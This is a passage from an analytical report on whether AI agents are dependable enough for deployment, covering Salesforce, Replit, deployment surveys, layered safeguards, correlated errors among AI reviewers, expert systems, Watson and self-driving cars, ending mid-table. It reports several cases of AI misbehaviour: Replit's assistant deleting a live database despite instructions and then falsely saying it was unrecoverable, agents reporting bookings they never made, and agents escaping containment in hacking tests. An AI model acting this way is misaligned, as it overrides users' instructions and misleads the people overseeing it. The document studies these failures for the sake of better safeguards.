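Yet support cases had fallen by only 5%, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*. The agents were handling about 45,000 conversations a week, on a site with three to four million visits a month. Many of the people who asked an agent a question would probably otherwise have read a help page instead of contacting support staff, so a resolved conversation often saves the staff no work. Open Magazine's *Salesforce’s AI Reality Check* recounts that Salesforce nevertheless cut its support staff from about 9,000 to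 5,000 in 2025, after projecting that Agentforce could handle nearly half of customer interactions.

Engage Evolution (2026), a marketing site, cites later Salesforce figures of 2.6 million conversations, 63% of them resolved. If this rate covers every conversation since the launch and Salesforce counted them the same way throughout, the agents resolved only about half of the most recent 1.6 million. The questions may have become harder, or Salesforce may have changed its definition of "resolved", so the drop isn't good evidence that the agents became less reliable.

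Salesforce's executives were more direct about the technology's faults. Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* that the company was relying less on generative AI within Agentforce. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, said that "we all had more confidence" a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, she blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when customers asked unrelated questions. Longport, which summarises the same report, adds that models began to omit instructions when given more than eight.

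Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Salesforce called this account an oversimplification. According to TechStory, the company said that Parulekar had been talking about customers who were moving beyond experiments, and that it was strengthening the software around the models without reducing the models' role.

The two accounts agree on what changed. Salesforce describes agents in which a language model interprets the customer's request and ordinary software with fixed rules carries out the critical actions. If a customer asks for a refund, for example, the model identifies the order, then a conventional program checks the purchase date against a 30-day limit and sends the money if the order qualifies. The model can't override that limit, though it might still identify the wrong order.

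Fixed rules also reduce the number of steps at which a model can go wrong. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes about 82% of tasks without an error. If ordinary software handles seven of those steps perfectly, the same model completes 94%. But somebody has to write the rules in advance, and a person still has to handle unusual requests that no rule covers.

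### The deleted database

Replit relied on instructions to control its coding assistant where it needed a technical barrier. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using the assistant to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted his production database anyway, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

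This was a failure of reliability, but Replit's fix didn't require a better model. An assistant with access only to a test copy of the data can't delete the original, even if it badly misunderstands an instruction.

| Company | What went wrong | What changed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Poor help with complicated questions | Recruited people and kept the chatbot | Cost-cutting and service quality |
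| Commonwealth Bank | Calls rose as it planned 45 redundancies | Kept the jobs, then reportedly cut hundreds of contractors a year later | Staffing forecast and labour dispute |
| Salesforce | Models missed instructions and lost focus | Put fixed rules around critical actions | Reliability |
| Replit | Assistant deleted live data | Separated live data from test data | Reliability and a missing safeguard |

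None of the four companies stopped using AI for the work. Other companies have. Ivanova mentions that McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI at its drive-throughs, where one customer's order came to 260 Chicken McNuggets. But a reversal alone is evidence only that a company's plan went wrong. The AI might have worked as expected while demand rose, or it might have made too many mistakes from the start. Likewise, a company might keep an unreliable chatbot because the savings outweigh the complaints.

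### Ten steps, then a person

News coverage also favours dramatic failures. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that companies were using. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in regular use or in a pilot. Among the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

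With only 60 answers, the margin of error on the 68% is about 12 percentage points. A step can be anything from running a single search to writing a whole program, so ten steps doesn't correspond to a particular METR time horizon.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the team had fixed the order of the tasks in advance. One agent that helps doctors get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but cannot change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

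*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) takes these limits as a sign that models aren't yet reliable enough for long autonomous work. That is probably right about many of the systems, since the teams mentioned how unpredictably agents plan. But the teams also limited steps because problems were complex and long runs take time, and even a perfectly reliable agent can be too slow. Pan and colleagues similarly call reliability the top challenge because 38% of respondents gave priority to "core technical performance", but that category also includes the ability to serve more users.

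People check most of the agents' work. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on human reviewers. Coding agents were an exception because teams could run tests. The insurance team found out about some mistakes only when a payment failed or a patient's approval was late. Such slow feedback also makes training difficult.

Two teams had a second model rate its confidence in each answer and sent the low-confidence answers to experts. They also had people check a random sample of the high-confidence answers. This check is sensible because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' own confidence often doesn't distinguish their successes from their failures.

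A better model doesn't automatically improve these products, because teams write their instructions and tests around a particular model's behavior, and a newer model can break them. Some teams therefore kept an old model running alongside its replacement. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that applications progress more slowly than the methods behind them, but the delay in these cases comes from a few engineers adjusting software, which shouldn't take decades.

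The study can't show how often agent projects fail, because the researchers deliberately looked for projects that had survived. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks. The teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are much weaker than the model that ported Bun, so agents may be less limited now. Even with the earlier limits, 83% of the builders who had compared their agent with other software or with people doing the work preferred the agent.

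### Are companies becoming more cautious?

A survey by the technology site VentureBeat seems to show companies tightening their limits on AI agents in the summer of 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of respondents who allowed agents to make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year, was 75% in July and 56% in August. Both figures exclude companies that don't use autonomous agents.

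The 56% is made up of 32% that already allowed such changes for certain low-risk agents or tasks in August and 24% that were working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Plumb doesn't split the July equivalent of the 56% into practice and plans, so companies may have dropped their plans without revoking permission from any agent already in use.

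It is also possible that little changed. VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers from its readers and panel members each month, and the August group had only 140 people. More of them made the final decision on buying AI, but the share fell among these decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%. The comparison also looks doubtful because reported use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in ways that the survey didn't measure.

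In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release said that, within the past year, at least one feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. This confirms that tests miss some failures, but it doesn't measure how often. If a company releases 50 features and each has a 2% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one is 64%. The survey would count that company the same as one that releases a single feature with a 64% chance of failure, even though the single feature is far less reliable.

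About a third of the companies in the August group that used agents already trusted some of them to make live changes without review. That would be surprising if agents were as unfit for unsupervised work as their worst failures suggest. Companies evidently find agents worth using, at least for tasks where they can limit the damage.

### Statistics about failed projects

The most famous statistic on this subject, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Challapally, Pease and colleagues published in July 2025 through Project NANDA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They described their findings as preliminary. Their summary applies the 95% to pilots, but their breakdown by organisation implies a failure rate of 75%. In that breakdown, 60% of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had reached a pilot,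 and 5% had put a tool into use, so about a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to use the tool.

Even a 75% failure rate would not measure how unreliable the tools are, because pilots also end when employees prefer another tool or when nobody has connected the tool to the company's data. The same report found that 40% of organisations had successfully introduced general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, but articles about the 95% figure rarely mention this.

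Ivanova cites a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI services. It found that only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return on investment. This finding has a similar problem, because a project that promised to save $10 million and saved $6 million would fall short even if its AI worked perfectly well. The research firm Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Its reasons included rising costs and unclear business value as well as poor control of risk.

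Forrester and the software company Dynatrace have also reported that many agent projects get stuck as pilots. Both sell products or advice to companies in this position, and ITPro's *'Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it'* (2026) relays their findings without giving the number of companies surveyed. Forrester's percentages are less useful than its explanation, which is that companies face a "trust tax". They have to record every action an agent takes and be able to defend it to an auditor, which it says currently costs too much. An agent that does a task correctly nearly every time could therefore still be uneconomic in a bank or a hospital, which would have to pay to prove that the work was correct.

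## Does reliability belong to the model or to the organisation around it?

Replit and Salesforce made their AI agents more dependable by limiting what the agents could do, without improving the models. Engineers who study accidents in power plants and aircraft would expect this, because they look at the whole *sociotechnical system*, meaning the people, procedures, rules and machines that do a job together. Such a system can fail even when every part works as intended, and a well-designed one can work even though its parts often fail. If this holds for AI, organisations could get dependable results before the models themselves are dependable, and how soon would depend partly on how quickly organisations can change.

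### Accidents in which every part works

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one version of this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He singled out two properties of dangerous systems. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a major accident, however careful people are, though such accidents may be rare. Extra safety devices can cause new kinds of accident because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

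Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carrier crews, air traffic controllers and other groups that do dangerous work with few accidents, which became known as *high-reliability organisations*. Their members train constantly, report their own mistakes and check each other's work. On a carrier's deck, even the most junior sailor can stop flight operations. The Navy relies on large crews and extensive practice, which most businesses couldn't afford.

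Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, considers Perrow too pessimistic, because designers can often remove complexity and coupling instead of adding safeguards. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart, for example, so that there is time to correct a mistake. She also argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines, even though the sensors and the software each worked as specified.

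Leveson separates safety from reliability, which matters for AI. An agent that refers every refund request to a person will never send money to the wrong account, but it does no useful work. An organisation can nearly always make an agent safer by letting it do less, but getting it to finish more of its work correctly is harder.

### Layers of protection

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this tradition to agents. It recommends describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, while giving the agent as little authority as untrusted software. The agent gets only the permissions its task needs. A separate program, which the agent can't switch off, checks each action against those permissions before it takes effect. The company can widen the permissions in stages as it gathers evidence, and make actions reversible, for example by holding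 each payment for a day.

These layers can be strong together even if each is mediocre. Imagine an agent that attempts something harmful in one task out of 100. The permission check blocks 80% of the attempts, a human reviewer catches 80% of the rest, and the company can undo 90% of what gets through. The chance of lasting harm per task is

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00004

or one in 25,000.

Monitoring and incident reports help a company find the weak layers. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues sent to a US government standards centre, recommends copying aviation's anonymous reporting system. Pan, Hong and Xie add that a failure report needs a record of how much work the agent did. Ten failures in 100 tasks call for a very different response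 from ten in a million.

Adding an agent does not necessarily add a layer of protection. An agent that only summarises another's work may lose details without contributing any new evidence. The Princeton researchers also warn that agents can accept another agent's mistake as a premise when they use its output. This spread of errors is close to what Perrow meant by tight coupling.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

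Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. Take two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. Now let 30% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading manual that both of them learned from. Out of 1,000 errors, both reviewers miss the same 30 for this reason. Each misses another 70 for reasons of their own, and about five of those coincide by chance. Together they miss about 35, or 3.5%:

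0.03 + 0.07² ≈ 0.035

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It puts a floor under the error rate that more reviewers can't lower:

| Reviewers | Errors that all miss, if independent | If 30% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.00% |

Two reviewers who share the cause of only 15% of their misses would let through 2.2% of errors. Reviewers who share the cause of 30% of their misses would let through more than that, however many of them there were. So a company usually gains more from adding a different kind of reviewer than from adding another of the same kind.

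### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Software engineers once hoped to make very reliable programs by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority's output. To test the idea, in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

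*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points but found the circle through all three, which can be larger.

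Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs voting. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. About two thirds of the possible trios never failed. The others averaged 416 failures each and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them must have failed on about 419 cases. Voting corrected the mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of those that programs shared.

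Combining programs from different models improves reliability, but less than it would if their failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Letting five programs from different models vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

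Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead any model. Whatever the reason, an AI judge that shares a mistake with the model it is grading will mark that mistake as correct.

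For a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), a standard formula gives the number of independent votes it is worth:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. People often disagree about such sentences too, but the panel was still worth only two votes on a test with clearer right answers.

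*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.24 for another set of AI judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about four independent votes. If the same correlations held for reviewers who each miss 10% of errors, two of them would both miss between 3.2% and 4.5% of errors. The 3.5% in the example above is therefore realistic for a pair of AI reviewers.

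A group of people may catch a wider range of errors than a group of models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But the comparison favours people, because a majority of human annotators decided which answers were correct. Kohli's estimate also treats the annotators as interchangeable, which could hide habits that some of them share.

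### Can people catch what AI gets wrong?

A human reviewer has other weaknesses, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In the factories and aircraft cockpits she wrote about, designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest tasks but the least practice, because the machine does the everyday work. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over in an emergency starts without that knowledge.

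Watching the machine is no easier. Even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to supervise a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people, since the supervisor has no good way to tell which decisions are wrong.

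Reviewing an agent's code is easier in one respect, because the reviewer can usually take as long as necessary. But a programmer who no longer writes code will gradually lose the skill that reviewing requires. Reviewers may also relax as agents improve. If an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, 1% of the tasks end with an uncaught error. That rate stays the same if a better agent gets only 2% wrong but the reviewer, now used to good work, catches only half the errors.

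Nobody knows how often this happens with AI agents. The Princeton researchers call collaboration between people and agents on long tasks "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". Some errors do get through, such as the invented phone number that Apple's reviewers missed. Pan, Hong and Xie mention a report Deloitte prepared for the Australian government, which cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court. We can't calculate a rate from such cases because nobody reports the errors that reviewers caught.

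Checking can also take more work than it saves. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, unlike the agent that reports booking a flight when it hasn't.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the systems view to AI in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is a phishing email meant to get an employee to open a malicious attachment. The text reads like any other work email, and the model that writes it has no access to the attachment. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in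 software that scans incoming mail.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. They also agree that studying models makes sense when the worry is people relying on bad legal or medical advice. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, accepts some of their points but objects to the essay's title as too sweeping. It argues that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill.

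The reply seems right, especially about reliability. The phishing example works because the model lacks information. An agent that reports a false booking often has the failed transaction in its records, so missing information doesn't explain the error. Narayanan and Kapoor's later study with Rabanser also found large differences in calibration between models that ran in the same scaffold. Those differences came from the models, and a company that uses one has to work around its weaknesses or choose another.

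### Which forecast does this help?

The slow-diffusion view is more plausible if companies must rebuild their procedures before they can rely on AI. They would have to decide which actions need approval, train reviewers and settle who is responsible for mistakes. There is little direct evidence on how long this takes, but calculations of how much testing is needed suggest that it could take years in some places.

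To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one task in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day could reach that number in a month, but a hospital department with ten suitable cases a day would need more than eight years. Pan, Hong and Xie point out that such evidence may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools, so the department might have to start again with every new model. It could combine its results with those of other hospitals if they all used the same system in the same way.

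By the same arithmetic, AI companies have an advantage, because their agents could do 30,000 coding tasks in a very short time. These companies could also use agents as the organisation that checks the work, as Sumner did for the Bun port. His new instructions to the copies of Claude that reviewed the work took effect within hours, and human organisations rarely change their habits that fast.

The main weakness of this plan is that copies of one model probably share many blind spots. Bun's port also relied on more than a million automatic checks that no copy of Claude had invented. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an older model help supervise the newer one. This is better than having a model supervise its own copies, but Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make more similar errors. Experiments can provide an outside check on research, but only on questions they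 can settle quickly.

But a fast takeover doesn't require good safeguards. A company racing against rivals could accept weak ones because review delays every project, whereas the harm from skipping it is rare and may fall on other people. Replit added a safeguard after its assistant deleted a customer's data, but a company can't learn this way from a disaster that happens only once. Pan, Hong and Xie cite tests of agents' hacking skills in which agents escaped containment and affected real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or off. The tests are evidence that developers sometimes run agents with weak protection, but they don't show that competition was the reason.

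### What an organisation can't fix from outside

Measures outside the model do little about errors nobody can recognise, such as a flaw in a hospital's plan that shows only after two years. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that AI checkers, however many, judge work against a specification they did not write and cannot question. If the specification is wrong, they can all apply it correctly and still approve flawed work. That is a failure of the organisation, and a more reliable model might not prevent it.

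A company also has to check more of an agent's work if the agent can't tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks. If its confidence is a good guide, the company might find 90 of the errors by checking the 200 tasks the agent was least confident about. If its confidence is no better than chance, checking 200 tasks will find only about 20 errors. The company would have to check about 900 tasks to find 90, and would lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

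All these figures also hold only for ordinary errors. A model whose training rewarded work that merely looked right will make errors that are unusually hard to spot. A reviewer who misses 10% of ordinary errors might miss most of these, and so might a second reviewer with the same habits. Restricted permissions still help because they don't depend on anyone noticing the error, but a company can't deny an agent access to a live database if the agent's job is to run it.

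Some failures also happen too fast for anyone to review. Bainbridge wrote that processes that can go wrong within seconds need a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". She thought engineers should not build such a process if they can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

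## What happened to earlier AI systems that were capable but not dependable?

Long before agents based on language models existed, hospitals, computer makers and car companies tried AI that did well in tests. The best-known cases are the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, IBM's Watson, and self-driving cars. The slow-diffusion camp expects AI agents to follow a similar course, but these earlier systems each had problems for different reasons, only some of which apply to language models.

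### How an expert system reasoned

An *expert system* is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, usually as a long list of rules. Researchers at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. Its rules had the form "if A and B are true, then there is evidence for C". A separate part of the program, the *inference engine*, decided which rules to use.

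*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that MYCIN mostly reasoned backwards from a goal. To find out whether C was true, it looked for a rule of the form "if A and B, then C" and then checked A and B, either with further rules or by asking the doctor. For example, when it was considering tuberculous meningitis, it could ask how long the patient had had headaches, because a week of headaches before admission is a subtle sign of that disease.

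*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes an unusually careful test of MYCIN. A doctor who didn't know how the program worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended drugs from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions rated these recommendations, along with the treatment each patient had received. They didn't know who had made which recommendation, or that one set came from a computer.

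| Source of the recommendations | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the advice |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 of 10 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 |

MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a very small sample. Everyone's scores were low because the evaluators often disagreed. In one case MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, but the other four evaluators wanted a second drug as well and rated MYCIN's advice unacceptable. MYCIN always covered the treatable infections, while the student failed to do so three times. The test is good evidence that MYCIN was about as capable as a specialist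 at this one task when given a clean summary.

### Why doctors never used MYCIN

MYCIN's builders had planned to try it on hospital wards but never did. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons, most of which had nothing to do with the quality of its advice. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Doctors would have had to type in laboratory results that were already stored on other Stanford computers. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, although the researchers had found considerable evidence that they often chose badly. Two of the project's infection specialists were leaving, and the computer scientists wanted to work on newer problems.

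Development stopped in 1978. Within five years new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's knowledge out of date.

The group designed its next system, ONCOCIN, around a clinic's routine. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy, and doctors spent five to seven minutes at a terminal instead of filling in a paper form. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in May 1981. This suggests that a program like MYCIN could have gained users if it had fitted into their day. But *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE IN MEDICINE* (1987), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, found that hardly any medical programs were actively advising doctors.

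### The upkeep of XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, put an expert system called XCON into daily use. Its customers ordered computers with about 90 components each, and someone had to work out which cabinets, cables and drivers belonged together. DEC had tried and failed to write an ordinary program for this before it commissioned XCON, which started from the customer's order and applied rules until the design was complete. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

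If accuracy here means the share of orders XCON got right, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained mistakes. DEC evidently found this acceptable, and a missing cable is much easier to correct than a wrong antibiotic.

XCON was hard to keep accurate as DEC's products changed. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. A new rule could also interfere with an old one, and 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC created a new programming language for its successor. XCON stayed dependable only while DEC paid people to maintain it, and Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the system's most serious drawback.

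### Brittleness

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had planned for and usually didn't recognise their own limits. A brittle system may match a specialist on one case and fail badly on another that looks only slightly different.

He gave two examples from MYCIN. Doctors identified the cause of Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so if a user typed in the bacterium's name, the program returned "unrecognized response". If the user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then.

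The cholera answer is the more dangerous failure because it looks complete, whereas a doctor who reads the reply about Legionnaires' disease at least knows to look elsewhere. MYCIN could not detect its mistake about cholera because it stored facts about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none about illness or death. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a review by MYCIN's builders, concludes that the method suits narrow problems with a limited vocabulary, and MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms.

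McCarthy assumed that a doctor would know to treat the patient's diarrhoea as well. MYCIN was therefore reasonably safe for advising someone with common sense, but unsafe to use on its own.

Language models already have most of the knowledge that MYCIN lacked. Their training data includes text about cholera, dehydration and death, and nobody had to write a rule connecting the three. Anyone who expects AI agents to fail as expert systems did therefore needs a reason other than missing knowledge.

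The other half of McCarthy's diagnosis still applies, because today's systems also have trouble recognising their limits. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence is often a poor guide to whether they have succeeded. Some of XCON's maintenance problem also remains. Developers no longer edit thousands of rules by hand, but the product teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to adjust their instructions and tests when they changed models.

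### IBM Watson in cancer clinics

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* For each clue, it produced many possible answers, searched its stored texts for evidence, and estimated how likely it was that the best answer was right. It pressed the buzzer only when that estimate was high enough. In the final round of the first game, when every player has to answer, it answered "Toronto" in a category about US cities, but it showed five question marks after the name and had bet very little.

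Watson could often separate good answers from bad ones because every clue had one short correct answer, and IBM had thousands of old clues to train it on. Choosing a cancer treatment is different, since several treatments may be reasonable and the result may take years to appear.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on an adviser based on Watson, then shelved it before it entered routine use. University of Texas System auditors examined the project's contracts and payments, and expressly gave no opinion on the adviser's scientific basis or how well it functioned, though critics often cite their audit as proof that Watson didn't work. The auditors found that managers had bypassed normal purchasing procedures. They also noted that the adviser didn't work with the electronic records system the hospital had since adopted, which would have seriously hindered even a perfect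 adviser.

The evidence of unreliability is more direct for a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the health-news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. One was to give a drug that can cause serious bleeding to a patient who was already bleeding severely. That patient was apparently invented for a test, and the documents didn't identify anyone harmed by the advice.

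The documents traced the problem partly to how the system was trained. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained it on a small number of made-up cases and their own preferred treatments. It therefore learned what a few specialists would recommend, which wasn't necessarily what had worked best for real patients.

### Agreement with doctors

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured *concordance*, the share of cases in which its advice matched that of local doctors. Concordance was 93% for breast cancer at a hospital in Bangalore, about 49% for colon cancer at one in South Korea, and 12% for stomach cancer at one in China.

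High concordance doesn't show that a system is useful, because doctors gain little from a program that recommends what they were going to do anyway. Some of the disagreement arose because Asian hospitals use different drugs and guidelines from American ones, so low concordance doesn't show that the system is wrong either. The Bangalore figure was only 73% when Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's advice with the doctors' original recommendations. It rose to 93% because the doctors changed some of their recommendations when they reviewed cases again, after newer treatments had become available.

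MYCIN's evaluators had worked with much less money but used a better method, since they judged every recommendation without knowing its source. Neither kind of study measured whether patients lived longer.

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. It had spent about $4 billion buying companies to build the business. Unreliable technology was not necessarily the cause of this commercial failure, since IBM had promised much more than it could deliver and its products fitted poorly into hospitals.

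Today's AI companies could make the same mistakes, but they depend less on hospitals because many doctors have adopted ChatGPT on their own. Watson's history is more useful as a warning about evidence, since hospitals could learn very little from its genuine *Jeopardy!* win about how it would perform on work where nobody could quickly check the answer.

### From demonstration to driverless taxi

Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations decades before they entered passenger service. In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that did 98.2% of the steering itself. The researchers operated the accelerator and brakes, and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. In 2004 no vehicle got beyond about seven miles in the first desert race for driverless vehicles, but a year later five finished a 132-mile race.

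Forecasts followed the demonstrations. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Brin's forecast was about three years too early for the first ordinary passengers, and much further off if he meant most people. Elon Musk did worse when he predicted in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year.

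Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software for about five years, attributes such errors to the amount of work that remains after a successful demonstration. In about 2013, a friend at Google took him for a ride around Palo Alto in a self-driving car, and it made no mistakes. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about the same amount of work.

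Small differences in reliability matter at scale. A service that provides half a million rides a week would have 500 failures in that time if it got 99.9% of rides right, and five if it got 99.999% right. But a passenger on a single ride would be very unlikely to notice the difference.

Karpathy guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. If AI agents' time horizons double every four months, each nine takes them about 13 months under a constant hazard rate, or 22 months under the Weibull curve. The 22-month figure is within Karpathy's range, so his experience, often cited in support of slow progress, isn't clearly inconsistent with the faster forecasts. METR's 20-month doubling time for Tesla's software implies much slower progress, with each nine taking five and a half years even under a constant hazard rate.

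Karpathy's rule is also one engineer's impression. It describes how much work each nine of reliability takes, so a nine could take less time if more engineers shared the work, or if AI did much of it, as in the fast-takeover forecast.

### How dependable are Waymo's cars?

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that state data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, although nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger.

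The cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) relays Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the same areas:

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
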